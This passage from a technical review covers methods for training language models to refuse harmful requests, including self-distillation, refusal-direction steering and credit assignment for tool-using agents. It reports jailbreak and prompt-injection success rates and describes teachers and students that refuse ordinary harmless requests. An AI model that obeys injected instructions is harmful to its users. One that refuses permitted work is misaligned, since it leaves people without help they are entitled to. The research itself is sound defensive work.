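| Positions trained | No adaptive limit | Fixed limit of 128 tokens | Adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 83.5 | 84.2 | 86.1 |
| Pivot, Intent and Risk | 89.2 | 90.0 | 91.1 |
| The 2% with the highest divergence | | 85.3 | |
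| A random 2% | | 80.4 | |

Choosing positions by class helped more than limiting the length, adding between five and six points whatever the limit. With the classes in place, the adaptive limit was only about one point better than stopping every response at 128 tokens. Even training on all positions with a limit of 32 tokens produced 80.3% safe responses, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding that most of the divergence comes before the 30th token.

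The differences of one or two points may be noise. When the team varied the rescue rate required for a longer response, average safety was 83.8% with a threshold of 0.25, 87.3% with 0.50, 91.2% with 0.75 and 87.5% with 1. A threshold of 0.25 should allow long responses early on. Having no adaptive limit allows even longer ones, yet that version scored 89.2%, more than five points higher than the version with the 0.25 threshold. If long responses are harmful, this is hard to explain unless separate runs vary by several points.

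Training on a random 2% of positions is a surprisingly strong baseline. With the same 128-token limit, it raised safety by 26.0 points, while training on every position raised it by 29.8. Choosing the positions by class raised safety by 35.6 points, so random positions gave nearly three quarters of that gain.

The team also trained the model on one class at a time:

| Class | Average safety | Trained positions per response | Accuracy, mathematics and programming |
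|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 79.3 | 115.2 | 60.5 |
| Other | 79.1 | 7.1 | 60.7 |
| Function | 75.6 | 1.8 | 61.0 |
| Pivot | 78.0 | 0.3 | 62.2 |
| Risk | 83.9 | 1.1 | 61.9 |
| Intent | 89.3 | 0.5 | 62.1 |

The three supposedly irrelevant classes do carry information about safety. Training on each one raised safety by more than 20 points, from 54.4% to between 75.6% and 79.3%. Two of them did better than Pivot, the class that marks the turn from compliance to refusal.

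One likely reason is that the class depends only on the top token from each model, while the loss compares 512 tokens. Suppose the teacher's most likely next token is "the" and the student's is "a", but the teacher also gives "illegal" a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it almost none. The word lists put this position in the Function class, yet training on it would make the student more likely to write "illegal". The student also uses the same parameters at every position, so moving it towards a refusing teacher at one position can change what it does at others.

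The classes still differ in important ways. Intent positions alone brought safety to within two points of the full method, even though they averaged fewer than one for every two responses. The three safety classes preserved about one more point of accuracy than the others, but accuracy on the programming test often varied by more than that between repeated evaluations of the same model.

The team ranks the classes by safety gain per trained position, which makes Pivot look 330 times as efficient as Consistent. This exaggerates the difference, because Pivot's total gain was slightly smaller and was divided by very few positions. The result for the random 2% shows that the first few positions trained account for most of the improvement, so a class with many positions will look inefficient by this measure.

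Another experiment used plain self-distillation but replaced the frozen teacher with the current student every 100 steps. Average safety rose from 83.5% to 91.6%, but reasoning accuracy fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. Kim and colleagues found a similar drop in mathematics performance when the teacher changed along with the student. EOPSA was almost as safe without the drop in reasoning accuracy, which is perhaps the best evidence for its selective approach.

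### SafeSteer's teacher

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, restricted training in a different way and used a different kind of teacher. Instead of giving a copy of the model an instruction, they changed its hidden states. Earlier research had found that a single direction in these states can control whether a model refuses. Li and colleagues located the direction by comparing the model's hidden states on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions. The teacher is a copy of the model that adds this direction, d, to the hidden state h entering one layer, at every token:

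new h = h + d

The resulting teacher refuses almost everything. Across the four models, it refused between 96.5% and 100% of 805 ordinary AlpacaEval requests, including "Who is Larry Page?" and a question about cleaning a showerhead. The student therefore can't learn from it how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. That distinction has to come from the student's earlier training and from the choice of training prompts, which are all harmful.

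Li and colleagues argue that steering the hidden states gives a more reliable teacher than a prompt does. Their steered teachers had an average attack success rate of at most 0.07%, compared with 0.7% to 4.5% for teachers with a safety prompt. But the prompt only described a "safety-conscious assistant" and told it never to produce harmful content. Fu and colleagues found that a vague instruction makes a much weaker teacher than a strict one, and Li and colleagues did not test a strict one. Also, a teacher that refuses every request will have a low attack success rate even if its judgement is poor.

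### A vote for 50 tokens

Before training, SafeSteer selects the vocabulary items that the refusal direction affects most:

1. The steered teacher writes eight refusals to each of the 160 harmless instructions. Only the first seven tokens count for the Qwen models and the first five for the Llama models.
2. At each position, the algorithm calculates log( teacher's probability ÷ original model's probability ) for every token in the vocabulary.
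3. The 200 tokens with the highest values get one vote each.
4. The 50 tokens with the most votes overall form the safety set.

If the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.09 and the original model gives it 0.001, the value is ln 90, or 4.5. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a higher value, 6.9, although both models would almost never write it. Counting votes instead of adding the values limits such a token's influence, because each position can give it at most one vote.

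The number of tokens taken from each refusal affects which words are selected. When Li and colleagues used only the first token, the set contained openings such as "I" and "Sorry". When they used seven tokens, words that explain a refusal, such as "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful", became more prominent.

Training on poorly selected tokens can also make a model much less safe. When the unmodified Llama-3-8B wrote the responses for the vote, the selected tokens were mostly line breaks and other formatting. Training on them raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%.

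During training, the student writes eight responses to each harmful prompt. The loss at each position is

loss = sum over the 50 tokens of p(token) × log( p(token) ÷ q(token) )

where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. SafeSteer averages this loss over all positions. The formula looks like a KL divergence with the student first, except that the sum leaves out every token outside the set.

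### SafeSteer's results

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models and two Llama models on 100 harmful prompts. All four were instruction-tuned chat models that write no separate reasoning trace and already refused nearly all the harmful requests in the tests. The attack success rates below are averages over seven sets of harmful requests. General ability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, instruction following, mathematics and programming. The models always chose their most likely token in the safety tests and most of the ability tests. Each cell shows results before and after training.

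| Model | Attack success rate (%) | Best other method (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 → 0.9 | 1.1 | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 → 1.6 | 3.8 | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 → 4.1 | 2.7 | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 → 3.5 | 2.5 | 63.6 → 63.2 |

Li and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B after training, but their seven separate rates average 1.60%. With either figure, SafeSteer cut the attack success rate by about two thirds on both Qwen models and beat the five other methods they tested.

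The results on the Llama models were much weaker. On Llama-3-8B, the rate fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. Most of that drop came from HarmBench, where the rate fell from 2.5% to 1.5%, and three of the seven rates didn't change. Li and colleagues used a learning rate ten times smaller for the Llama models than for the Qwen models, which may explain much of the difference.

General ability held up well in this setting, but not in all others. When the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 1, which makes less likely tokens more common, Llama-3.2-3B's average fell from 60.1 to 55.6 after training, and its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 35.4% to 23.8%. Its attack success rate fell only from 5.9% to 4.9%.

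The student did not become as cautious as its teacher. After training, it refused 1.2% to 4.0% of ordinary AlpacaEval requests, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before. But most of these requests are unrelated to anything dangerous, and Li and colleagues did not use XSTest or a similar set of harmless questions that sound harmful, where over-refusal is most likely to appear. They also did not test attacks such as PAIR or GCG.

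To check whether the restriction to 50 tokens helps, Li and colleagues trained a version whose loss covered the whole vocabulary. Its average score on mathematics and programming was lower for all four models, by 0.4 to 3.9 points, which suggests the restriction protects general ability. However, they reported no safety results for the full-vocabulary version, so it isn't clear how the restriction affects safety.

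### The missing part of the divergence

A complete KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the student matches the teacher. Because SafeSteer leaves tokens out of the sum, the result can be negative, and it can be zero even when the student and teacher differ.

Suppose the safety set has one token, to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.8 and the student gives a probability of p. The restricted loss is p × ln(p ÷ 0.8). If all other tokens count as one outcome, the complete divergence also includes a term for them, (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) ÷ 0.2).

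| Student's probability p | Restricted loss | With the rest included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.14 | 1.34 |
| 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The slope of the restricted loss is ln(p ÷ 0.8) + 1, so the loss is lowest at p = 0.8 ÷ e, or about 0.29, where the slope is zero. A student that already matched the teacher at 0.8 could reduce its loss by becoming less likely to refuse.

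*ResOPD* (Yang, Xing et al., 2026) proves the general version of this result for distillation on any fixed set of tokens. The loss is lowest when the student gives each token in the set 1/e, or about 37%, of the probability the teacher gives it. If the teacher puts 90% of its probability on the set, the student with the lowest loss puts only 33% there and can distribute the other 67% in any way outside the set.

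Neither the main text nor the appendices of *SafeSteer* correct for this, and its project page describes leaving the other tokens "unconstrained" as part of the design. The problem mostly disappears if the training code treats each coefficient p × log(p ÷ q) as a fixed number when it calculates the update, but the published description does not mention this step. Yang and colleagues show that, with fixed coefficients, the student matches the teacher on the selected tokens at the optimum, although the loss still does not determine how the remaining probability is divided.

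SafeSteer can still improve safety with this loss if the student's probability starts far below 37%. In the example, a student with a probability of 0.05 moves up towards 0.29. Training also lasts only 25 updates (one pass through 100 prompts in batches of four), which is probably too few to reach the minimum. But if a model already refuses confidently, the loss may push it the wrong way. This could partly explain why the gains on the Llama models were small, though their lower learning rate is a simpler explanation.

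The same arithmetic may explain why general ability fell on all four models when Li and colleagues put the teacher first in the divergence, as EOPSA does. If that version used the same 50 tokens, its loss in the one-token example would be 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ p), which keeps falling until p reaches 1. Training would then keep pushing the student towards refusal words even after p passes the teacher's 0.8. EOPSA found that putting the teacher first worked best, but its loss compares 512 tokens at each position. These usually hold almost all of the probability, so omitting the rest should make little difference.

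### Ways to restore it

Li and colleagues tested only one remedy, rescaling the probabilities of the 50 tokens so that they add up to 1 for each model. Each cell gives the result without and with rescaling.

| Model | Attack success rate (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9 / 0.7 | 71.4 / 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 / 0.2 | 69.2 / 66.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.1 / 4.2 | 62.9 / 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.5 / 3.3 | 63.2 / 62.9 |

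Rescaling made three of the four models safer but reduced the general ability of all four. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 48.7%. Li and colleagues suggest that, without the original probabilities as an anchor, training inflates the probabilities of the 50 tokens and lowers those of the rest of the vocabulary.

*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) explains why this can happen. After rescaling, the loss depends only on the ratios between the selected tokens' probabilities. In one of the paper's examples, the student's total probability for these tokens falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while their ratios stay the same. The rescaled loss stays at zero, but the complete divergence rises from zero to 0.34. The rescaled loss therefore doesn't directly push the total up or down, and it doesn't stop the total from drifting as the model's parameters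 change. The original version of SafeSteer does anchor the total, but at 37% of the teacher's probability.

Research on general distillation has reached the opposite conclusion about rescaling. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training collapsed quickly without rescaling. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* reports that a student can lower its loss by moving probability outside the selected tokens, where the loss doesn't measure it. The difference probably arises because these methods select the most likely tokens at each position. Those tokens hold nearly all the probability, so a loss that rewards cutting their total to 37% would ruin the output. SafeSteer's 50 words have little probability at most positions in ordinary text, which limits the damage.

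A simpler correction is to treat all the other tokens as one extra item. With P and Q as the student's and teacher's total probabilities for the selected tokens, the extra term is

(1 − P) × log( (1 − P) ÷ (1 − Q) )

This restores a true divergence, and in the one-token example the minimum moves back to 0.8. The term fixes the total probability of the other tokens but not how it is divided among them, so SafeSteer could still let ordinary words keep their relative probabilities. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a term of this kind and found that removing it made the trained model worse. Li and colleagues did not try such a term, so it is unclear how much of SafeSteer's success comes from choosing the right words and how much from stopping after 25 updates.

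## Does it matter where the signal falls?

Training on a few selected tokens makes sense only if researchers can identify the tokens that determine whether the model refuses, and if a signal on those tokens works better than one spread over the whole response. The evidence on the first condition comes from safety research, but most of the evidence on the second comes from search and customer-service agents.

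### The first token and the first few steps

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared three R1 derivatives with ordinary chat models from the same model families. In the chat models, they identified the attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one) that contribute most to refusals. From these heads they derived a refusal direction v for each of the L layers, and then measured

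refusal strength at token t = (1 ÷ L) × sum over layers of (hidden state at t · v)

While reading a harmful prompt, a reasoning model and its chat counterpart have fairly similar refusal strength. At the first generated token, refusal strength stays high in the chat model but drops sharply in the reasoning model.

When Yang and colleagues forced the response to begin with "Safety", the attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 37% to 4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49% to 20% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Longer safety phrases of up to eight tokens were not consistently better. Adding the refusal direction to the hidden states at the first token reduced the rates to 7% and 15%.

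They also trained an artificial token to sit between the prompt and the reasoning. It reduced the rates to 2% and 5%, whereas a token trained in the same way for the start of the prompt gave rates of 42% and 65%, higher than with no token. Position matters here, but both positions come before the reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that the first reasoning token matters more than the fiftieth. The token between the prompt and the reasoning also raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 5% to 12% on the larger model and from 13% to 37% on the smaller one.

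The drop may mark the point where the model starts working on a task, rather than a decision to comply. The vast majority of sampled responses to harmful prompts began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model later refused, and the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal strength also dropped on harmless prompts. The size of the drop doesn't track safety either. Relative to the strength of the signal, the gap between the reasoning model and its chat counterpart widened by 189% for the 8-billion-parameter model and by only 20% for the 7-billion-parameter one, which is the less safe of the two.

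In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) intervened over a slightly longer stretch, in models that reason about images and text. A reward model scores each reasoning step as the model writes it. If the score falls below a threshold, the algorithm rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again. On Hades, a set of image-based attacks, this method cut one model's attack success rate from 69% to 6%. Inserting "Wait, think again" instead did not bring the reasoning up to the safety threshold, so the pause alone doesn't explain the effect.

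Ghosal and colleagues then allowed the intervention only in the first few steps. In three models, each tested on a different set of attacks, intervening in the first one to three steps produced most of the improvement, and continuing for longer added little. This shows that early correction is enough, but because they always started from the first step, it doesn't show that later correction would fail.

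### A collapse at the end

*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025) located the problem at the other end of the trace, in its last few tokens. Yin, Leong and colleagues trained a classifier on 256 examples to tell refusals from ordinary answers using the hidden state at the last token. They applied it to every token of the reasoning and treated its output as a measure of the model's intention to refuse. In poorly aligned models, including the 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1 derivatives, this score rose, levelled off, and fell abruptly at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the trace. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no fall.

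The classifier may be detecting dangerous subjects as well as intention, because its examples of refusals came from harmful prompts and its examples of ordinary answers came from everyday ones. However, that wouldn't easily explain why the score falls at the closing marker in some models and not in others.

Yin and colleagues traced the fall to a small number of attention heads that work against refusal. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%. Their formula switches a head off at every token, so the result links the failure to particular heads but not to the end of the trace specifically.

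They also used the fall to choose training data, selecting the 700 of 40,000 safety examples with the largest difference between the highest score during the reasoning and the final score. Training on these reduced the success rate of JailbreakBench attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model from 32% to 5%, compared with 2.5% after training on all 40,000. The main comparison doesn't include 700 examples chosen at random, so the fall may not be what made this selection work. The method also selects whole examples rather than putting extra training signal on the final tokens.

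### Whether the locations conflict

| Study | What it measures | Where it finds a change |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Strength along a chat model's refusal direction | Drop at the first generated token |
| Ghosal and colleagues | Attack success after early correction | Most of the gain within one to three steps |
| Yin and colleagues | Output of a refusal classifier | Fall at the last few tokens of the trace |
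| Ri and colleagues | Difference between responses that end in refusal and in compliance | Large at the start and end, small in between |

The results of Yang et al. and Yin et al. could both be right, although they look contradictory because both teams studied the R1 derivatives with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The refusal signal could drop when the reasoning starts, recover as the model reasons about the danger, and drop again when it turns to the answer. The two teams also defined the signal differently.

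Ri and colleagues' measure instead compares responses with each other. Suppose refusal strength falls from 10 to 4 in responses that end in refusal, and from 8 to 2 in those that end in compliance. Yang and colleagues would see a collapse in both groups, but a classifier would separate the groups as well as before, because the difference between them is still 2. So the first token can both show a collapse and predict the outcome.

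These measurements show where a signal changes or where an intervention works, but none of them identifies one place where the model decides. An intervention can work at a place where the model wouldn't have changed course by itself.

### How much the trace changes the answer

Ri and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning affects the outcome in four open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. They cut traces off at different points and sampled eight responses from each cut. Their measure of disagreement is

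4 × q × (1 − q)

where q is the share of the eight responses that refuse. It is 0 if all eight agree and 1 if they split evenly, and eight coin flips would average 0.875. After only 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 for every model. A single dissenting response gives 0.44, so more than half of the cuts must have produced eight responses with the same outcome.

Turning reasoning on or off changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. No model had lower rates of both harmful compliance and over-refusal when it reasoned. Three models complied more with both harmful and harmless requests when they reasoned, while GPT-oss-20B refused more.

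The researchers then looked for places where a trace switched from leaning towards refusal to leaning towards compliance, or the reverse. They sampled 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the answers, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. The switches that did have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the expected direction.

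The text of a trace still matters. Peng and colleagues halved a model's share of safe answers by starting its trace with another model's bad reasoning, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment, inserting a single word was enough. A model's own trace seems to matter less mainly because it rarely changes direction.

Training had little effect on this. On Ri and colleagues' deliberately difficult prompts, ThinkSafe reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 87% to 31% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 45%. STAIR reduced harmful compliance to 54% and increased refusals by the same amount. Across the models tested, both methods also tended to reduce the number of switches that affected the answer.

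OPSA's signal is strongest in the first ten tokens, which is a sensible place for it if the outcome is usually settled early. But that doesn't prove that concentrating a training signal there works better than spreading it out.

### Credit on the right turns and on random ones

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind SARA, tested this directly on tool-using agents in *Coverage, Not Targeting*. In their main experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model served simulated retail customers by looking up and changing records in a database. The graded reward was based on how much of the required database change the agent completed.

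GRPO turned that reward into one advantage for the whole episode, and the team spread it over the agent's turns in three ways. The first version gave the full advantage to every turn, as standard GRPO does. The second divided it among the turns that made visible progress. The third, the shuffled control, assigned the same shares to random turns. This keeps the credit equally concentrated and removes only the information about which turns made progress. If that information is useful, the third version should do worse than the second.

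In each repetition, all versions trained on the same batch of 48 episodes. The table shows the credit for an eight-turn episode with an advantage of +1, and then the average share of required database changes the model got right on new tasks.

| Training signal | Credit in the example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 0.522 |
| 0/1 reward, every turn | +1 for each turn | 0.484 |
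| Graded reward, every turn | +1 for each turn | 0.563 |
| Graded reward, turns with visible progress | +1 for the final database change, 0 for the rest | 0.510 |
| Graded reward, random turns | +1 for one random turn, 0 for the rest | 0.513 |

Crediting real progress did no better than crediting random turns, and both did worse than spreading credit evenly. The reward didn't need fine grading, since one with only three levels scored 0.560.

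These scores are noisy. When the team retested the same trained models, individual scores moved by as much as 0.16, three times the effect of concentrating the credit. Testing all versions in the same batch helps, but the 95% interval for the difference between random and targeted credit still ran from −0.07 to +0.10, which is too wide to rule out a useful benefit from targeting.

A second experiment, on the multi-step tool-use benchmark BFCL, gave a clearer result. Over eight repetitions, the success rate was 3.6 percentage points lower with targeted credit than with even spreading, and 3.4 points lower with random credit. The interval for the difference between targeted and random credit was within about 3 points either way.

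### Why spreading the credit might help

Zhou and colleagues explain this result by coverage, meaning how many of the necessary steps receive credit. To exchange an item, an agent has to find the customer, retrieve the order, look up the replacement and record the exchange. Only the last action changes the database, so only that action counts as visible progress. In 98% of episodes, all the targeted credit went to a single turn, although success took five to eight tool calls. The earlier lookups received none, even though the agent had to find 95% of the identifiers in the final database changes because the customer's instructions didn't include them. Crediting a random turn also covers only one step, which would explain why it did about as well.

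They summarise the situation with a ratio:

density = number of necessary steps that the checker can score ÷ number of necessary steps

For the retail tasks, this density is between 1/8 and 1/5. In a small simulation where each step counted only if all the earlier ones were correct, concentrated credit outperformed evenly spread credit only when the density reached about 0.8. Concentrating credit can therefore work, but it needs a checker that covers most of the steps that matter.

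The difference in total credit could also explain the result, since even spreading gives out eight times as much in the eight-turn example. The team limited the size of the updates to compensate, then ran a more direct test in which every version had the same total credit. This test used ToolACE-2-8B, a Llama-based model specialised in tool use. The table shows how each version's success rate differed, in percentage points, from the rate when the credit was spread evenly over all turns.

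| Turns that receive credit | Difference |
|---|---|
| One, with the most visible progress | −4.8 |
| About three, with visible progress | −1.7 |
| About three, at random | −0.3 |
| All tool calls, about five or six | +1.0 |

Covering more turns helped even when the total credit was held constant. Standard GRPO, which gives the full advantage to every turn, scored another 3.3 points above the reference, so the amount of credit mattered too.

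All the comparisons on language models cover only the first update from one batch. After that, each version would generate its own episodes, so the versions would no longer learn from the same data. Stopping after one update makes the experiment unusually well controlled, but the results don't show what happens over hundreds of updates.

### Turn-level credit that did help

A method called *TRACE*, unrelated to the reasoning-safety benchmark of the same name, trained search agents over many updates and found a benefit from turn-level credit. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how likely the known correct answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. Let d be the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. The credit for a tool call is

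credit = log( d before the call ÷ d after the call )

A search that reduces d from 4 to 2 gets a credit of 0.69, and one that finds nothing new gets 0. Like the changes in value in the step-level example, these credits add up to the overall change, so extra searches can't inflate the total. The method averages each turn's credit with that of the next two turns, because a search often helps only when the agent opens a page that the search found. It then gives this average a small weight and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

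On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed set of documents, reinforcement learning with turn-level credit raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 7.2 to 35.6. GRPO with only a final reward reached 30.0, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning in general, and turn-level credit added 5.6 points. On a 30-billion-parameter model, turn-level credit added 6.2 points to GRPO's 36.4.

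This result fits the coverage explanation better than it first appears, because *TRACE* keeps the final advantage on every turn and adds to it, and its credit can reach searches and page views that a database checker would miss. However, looking too far ahead lowered the score to 28.9, below plain GRPO, and giving the turn-level credit too much weight lowered it to 31.1. These were single training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

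*TRACE* has no shuffled control, so its gain may not come from crediting the right turns. The extra credit also provides a signal when all eight attempts at a question fail and GRPO's advantages are zero. If the training questions were as hard for the original model as BrowseComp-Plus, this would happen in 55% of groups at the start of training.

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) report mixed results for denser rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on text adventure games with rewards at different intervals. The RLOO algorithm compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

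| Steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 (end only) | 41% | 35% |
| About 3 | 29% | 55% |
| About 1 | 58% | 55% |

The model succeeded 29% of the time before training, so PPO gained nothing from the middle reward density and the most from the highest. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that reward density has to suit the algorithm. Poorly chosen intermediate rewards could also explain the pattern.

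They also tested a different kind of "dense" reward on programming tasks. GRPO reached a success rate of 22% when the reward was the share of unit tests passed, and 4.2% when the program had to pass all of them to earn a reward. The share of tests passed is still one number per episode, so it doesn't show which action helped. Like the graded reward in the retail experiment, it works by separating attempts that would otherwise all score zero.

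### A safety agent trained on whole trajectories

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to safety with MOSAIC, a method for training agents that use tools. At each turn, the agent writes a plan, optionally checks it for danger, and then either calls a tool, gives a final answer, or ends the task by calling a refusal tool.

The agent attempts each training task four times. A language model compares the attempts in pairs, including their intermediate steps, and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt earns 1 point for each win and half a point for each tie, so two wins and a tie score 2.5 out of 3. After adjustments for format and length, GRPO applies one advantage to everything the agent wrote in that attempt.

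The table shows results before and after training. The harm score measures how far the agent carries out malicious tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. Injection attacks hide instructions in the user's prompt (direct) or in a tool's output (indirect).

| Model | Harm score | Harmless tasks refused | Direct injection success | Indirect injection success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 40% → 33% |
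| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 46% → 43% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 28% → 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.02 → 0.03 | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% | 30% → 18% |

One score per attempt was enough for a clear safety gain on Qwen2.5-7B and for better resistance to injection on three of the four models. Phi-4 became less safe, but it had been refusing nearly half of the harmless tasks. Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B six more times, and its harm score ranged from 0.03 to 0.15. Every run improved on the original 0.18, but the scores varied enough that small differences between single runs mean little.

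They also replaced the pairwise comparisons with a judge that labels each attempt as appropriate or inappropriate. The harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.14, and the success rate of indirect injection rose from 33% to 44%. The difference in harm is within the range of repeated runs, but the difference in indirect injection is harder to attribute to chance. Pairwise comparisons can rank four attempts that would all get the same label, so fewer groups provide no training signal. The main experiments did not include turn-level credit, so they don't show whether a more localized signal would have done better.

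### From general tasks to safety

The benefit of separating similar attempts seems to carry over from general tasks to safety. Graded rewards helped in the retail and programming experiments, and pairwise comparisons appear to have helped MOSAIC. But reliable scores are harder to get in safety, where few judgements have anything as dependable as a real test suite. When Wang and Ammanabrolu replaced the real tests in the programming tasks with ones written by language models, success fell from 22% to between 7% and 9%.

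The case for spreading credit evenly applies less clearly to safety. It rests on tasks in which every step is necessary, whereas a safety violation can be a single action. Suppose an agent makes seven harmless lookups and then emails a password to a stranger. GRPO gives all eight turns the same negative advantage. A checker could detect the one step that matters, so the density is 1, and concentrated credit did better in the simulation under that condition. But if an agent reaches a dangerous result through a series of individually reasonable steps, penalising only the last one could repeat the retail agent's problem. Reasoning traces may differ from both cases, since Ri and colleagues found that most changes of direction in a trace had no effect on the answer.

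None of these studies ran the shuffled control on a safety task. That experiment would compare the effects of applying the same penalty to the passage a judge considers harmful, applying it to a random passage of the same length, and spreading it evenly. The closest result comes from EOPSA, where random positions gave nearly three quarters of the gain from selected ones. But each position in EOPSA has its own target from the teacher, so moving the signal also changes what the model learns.

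## How much training do the finer signals save?

Even if it's unclear where a signal should fall, many separate values per response could still reduce the amount of training needed. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, argues this by comparing training to chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, because the player finds out who won but not which moves mattered. Imitating someone else's answers is like watching a grandmaster, who makes strong moves in positions that a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation tries to combine the strengths of both by having the student play its own games while a teacher grades every move.

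### The argument from information

The argument has three premises:

1. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information per episode, however long the episode is.
2. A teacher's predictions at every token carry an amount that grows with the length of the episode.
3. A model that gets more information per episode needs fewer episodes.

*SRPO* (2026) presents a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen reflections on earlier attempts. The paper gives the first two amounts as O(1) and O(T) bits, where T is the number of tokens. This notation describes how the amounts scale with T, not how large or useful they are.

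The first premise is correct for a score of 0 or 1, and on difficult prompts the true amount is much less than one bit. If a response is safe with probability p, its score carries on average

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p) bits

This is 1 bit at p = 0.5 but only 0.08 bits at p = 0.01, where it takes about 12 episodes to collect one bit. The limit doesn't apply to graded scores. For example, when *ThinkSafe* ran GRPO for comparison, the safety reward was the guard model's estimated probability that the response was safe, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

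The second premise is also correct as a count. For a 900-token response and a vocabulary of 32,000, a teacher supplies 28.8 million probabilities. But most of them give the student no new information, and many of the rest have little to do with the goal. In *EOPSA*, the positions that the token filter kept accounted for an average of 7.3% of the total divergence from the teacher during training. The model still became safer than when it trained on every position, so more than 90% of that divergence was not needed.

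Experiments outside safety had similar results. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. With the same update budget, accuracy was 30.2% when the student learned from every token and 38.4% when it learned from a random 80% of them. The student may have been too small to learn everything from the larger teacher, but even when the two were the same size, training on a random 10% of tokens did nearly as well as training on all of them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, kept the 10% of positions where a small teacher's predictions before and after reinforcement learning differed most. This beat training on every position in seven of eight settings and tied in the eighth.

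In two comparisons, using thousands of times more numbers at each position also had a modest effect, adding two or three points at best. Zhao and colleagues, who developed self-distillation for mathematics, compared matching the teacher's whole distribution with using only the probability of the token the student wrote. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the whole distribution raised the score from 82.1% to 84.1% on one competition and from 57.3% to 60.0% on another, but it needed more memory. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) found no clear benefit. Its students kept 82% of the improvement the teacher got from extra context when they matched full distributions, and 84% when they imitated one sampled token per position.

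The third premise is that training is slow because the model lacks information. This may be wrong for safety, since a model that already knows how to refuse may need few bits to learn when to refuse. In *EOPSA*'s experiments, GRPO used 32 responses per step, so 200 steps of pass-or-fail scores would supply at most 6,400 bits. GRPO made all three models at least as safe as plain self-distillation did, even though self-distillation compared hundreds of tokens in every response.

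### The measured savings and the cost of the teacher

Some of the reported savings in mathematics are large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites the Qwen3 developers' own figures, in which on-policy distillation reached 74.4% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920. The guide reports that distillation needs 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than GRPO for the same performance. Because distillation can also use shorter responses and smaller batches, the guide says it needs 50 to 100 times less computation.

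These last two figures match the ones Thinking Machines obtained by training a model with reinforcement learning and then distilling the result back into the original model. The student recovered the teacher's ability quickly, but only after the reinforcement learning had produced that teacher. Qwen3's distillation also relied on a separate, stronger teacher. Leaving out the compute used to train the teacher is reasonable if the teacher already exists. Otherwise, the comparison counts only the distillation, which takes less compute than training the teacher.

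Self-distillation avoids this problem because the teacher is a copy of the student, but that makes the source of the extra information less obvious. OPSA uses the same instruction for every harmful prompt, so the only outside information for each new prompt is the one-bit label of harmful or harmless.

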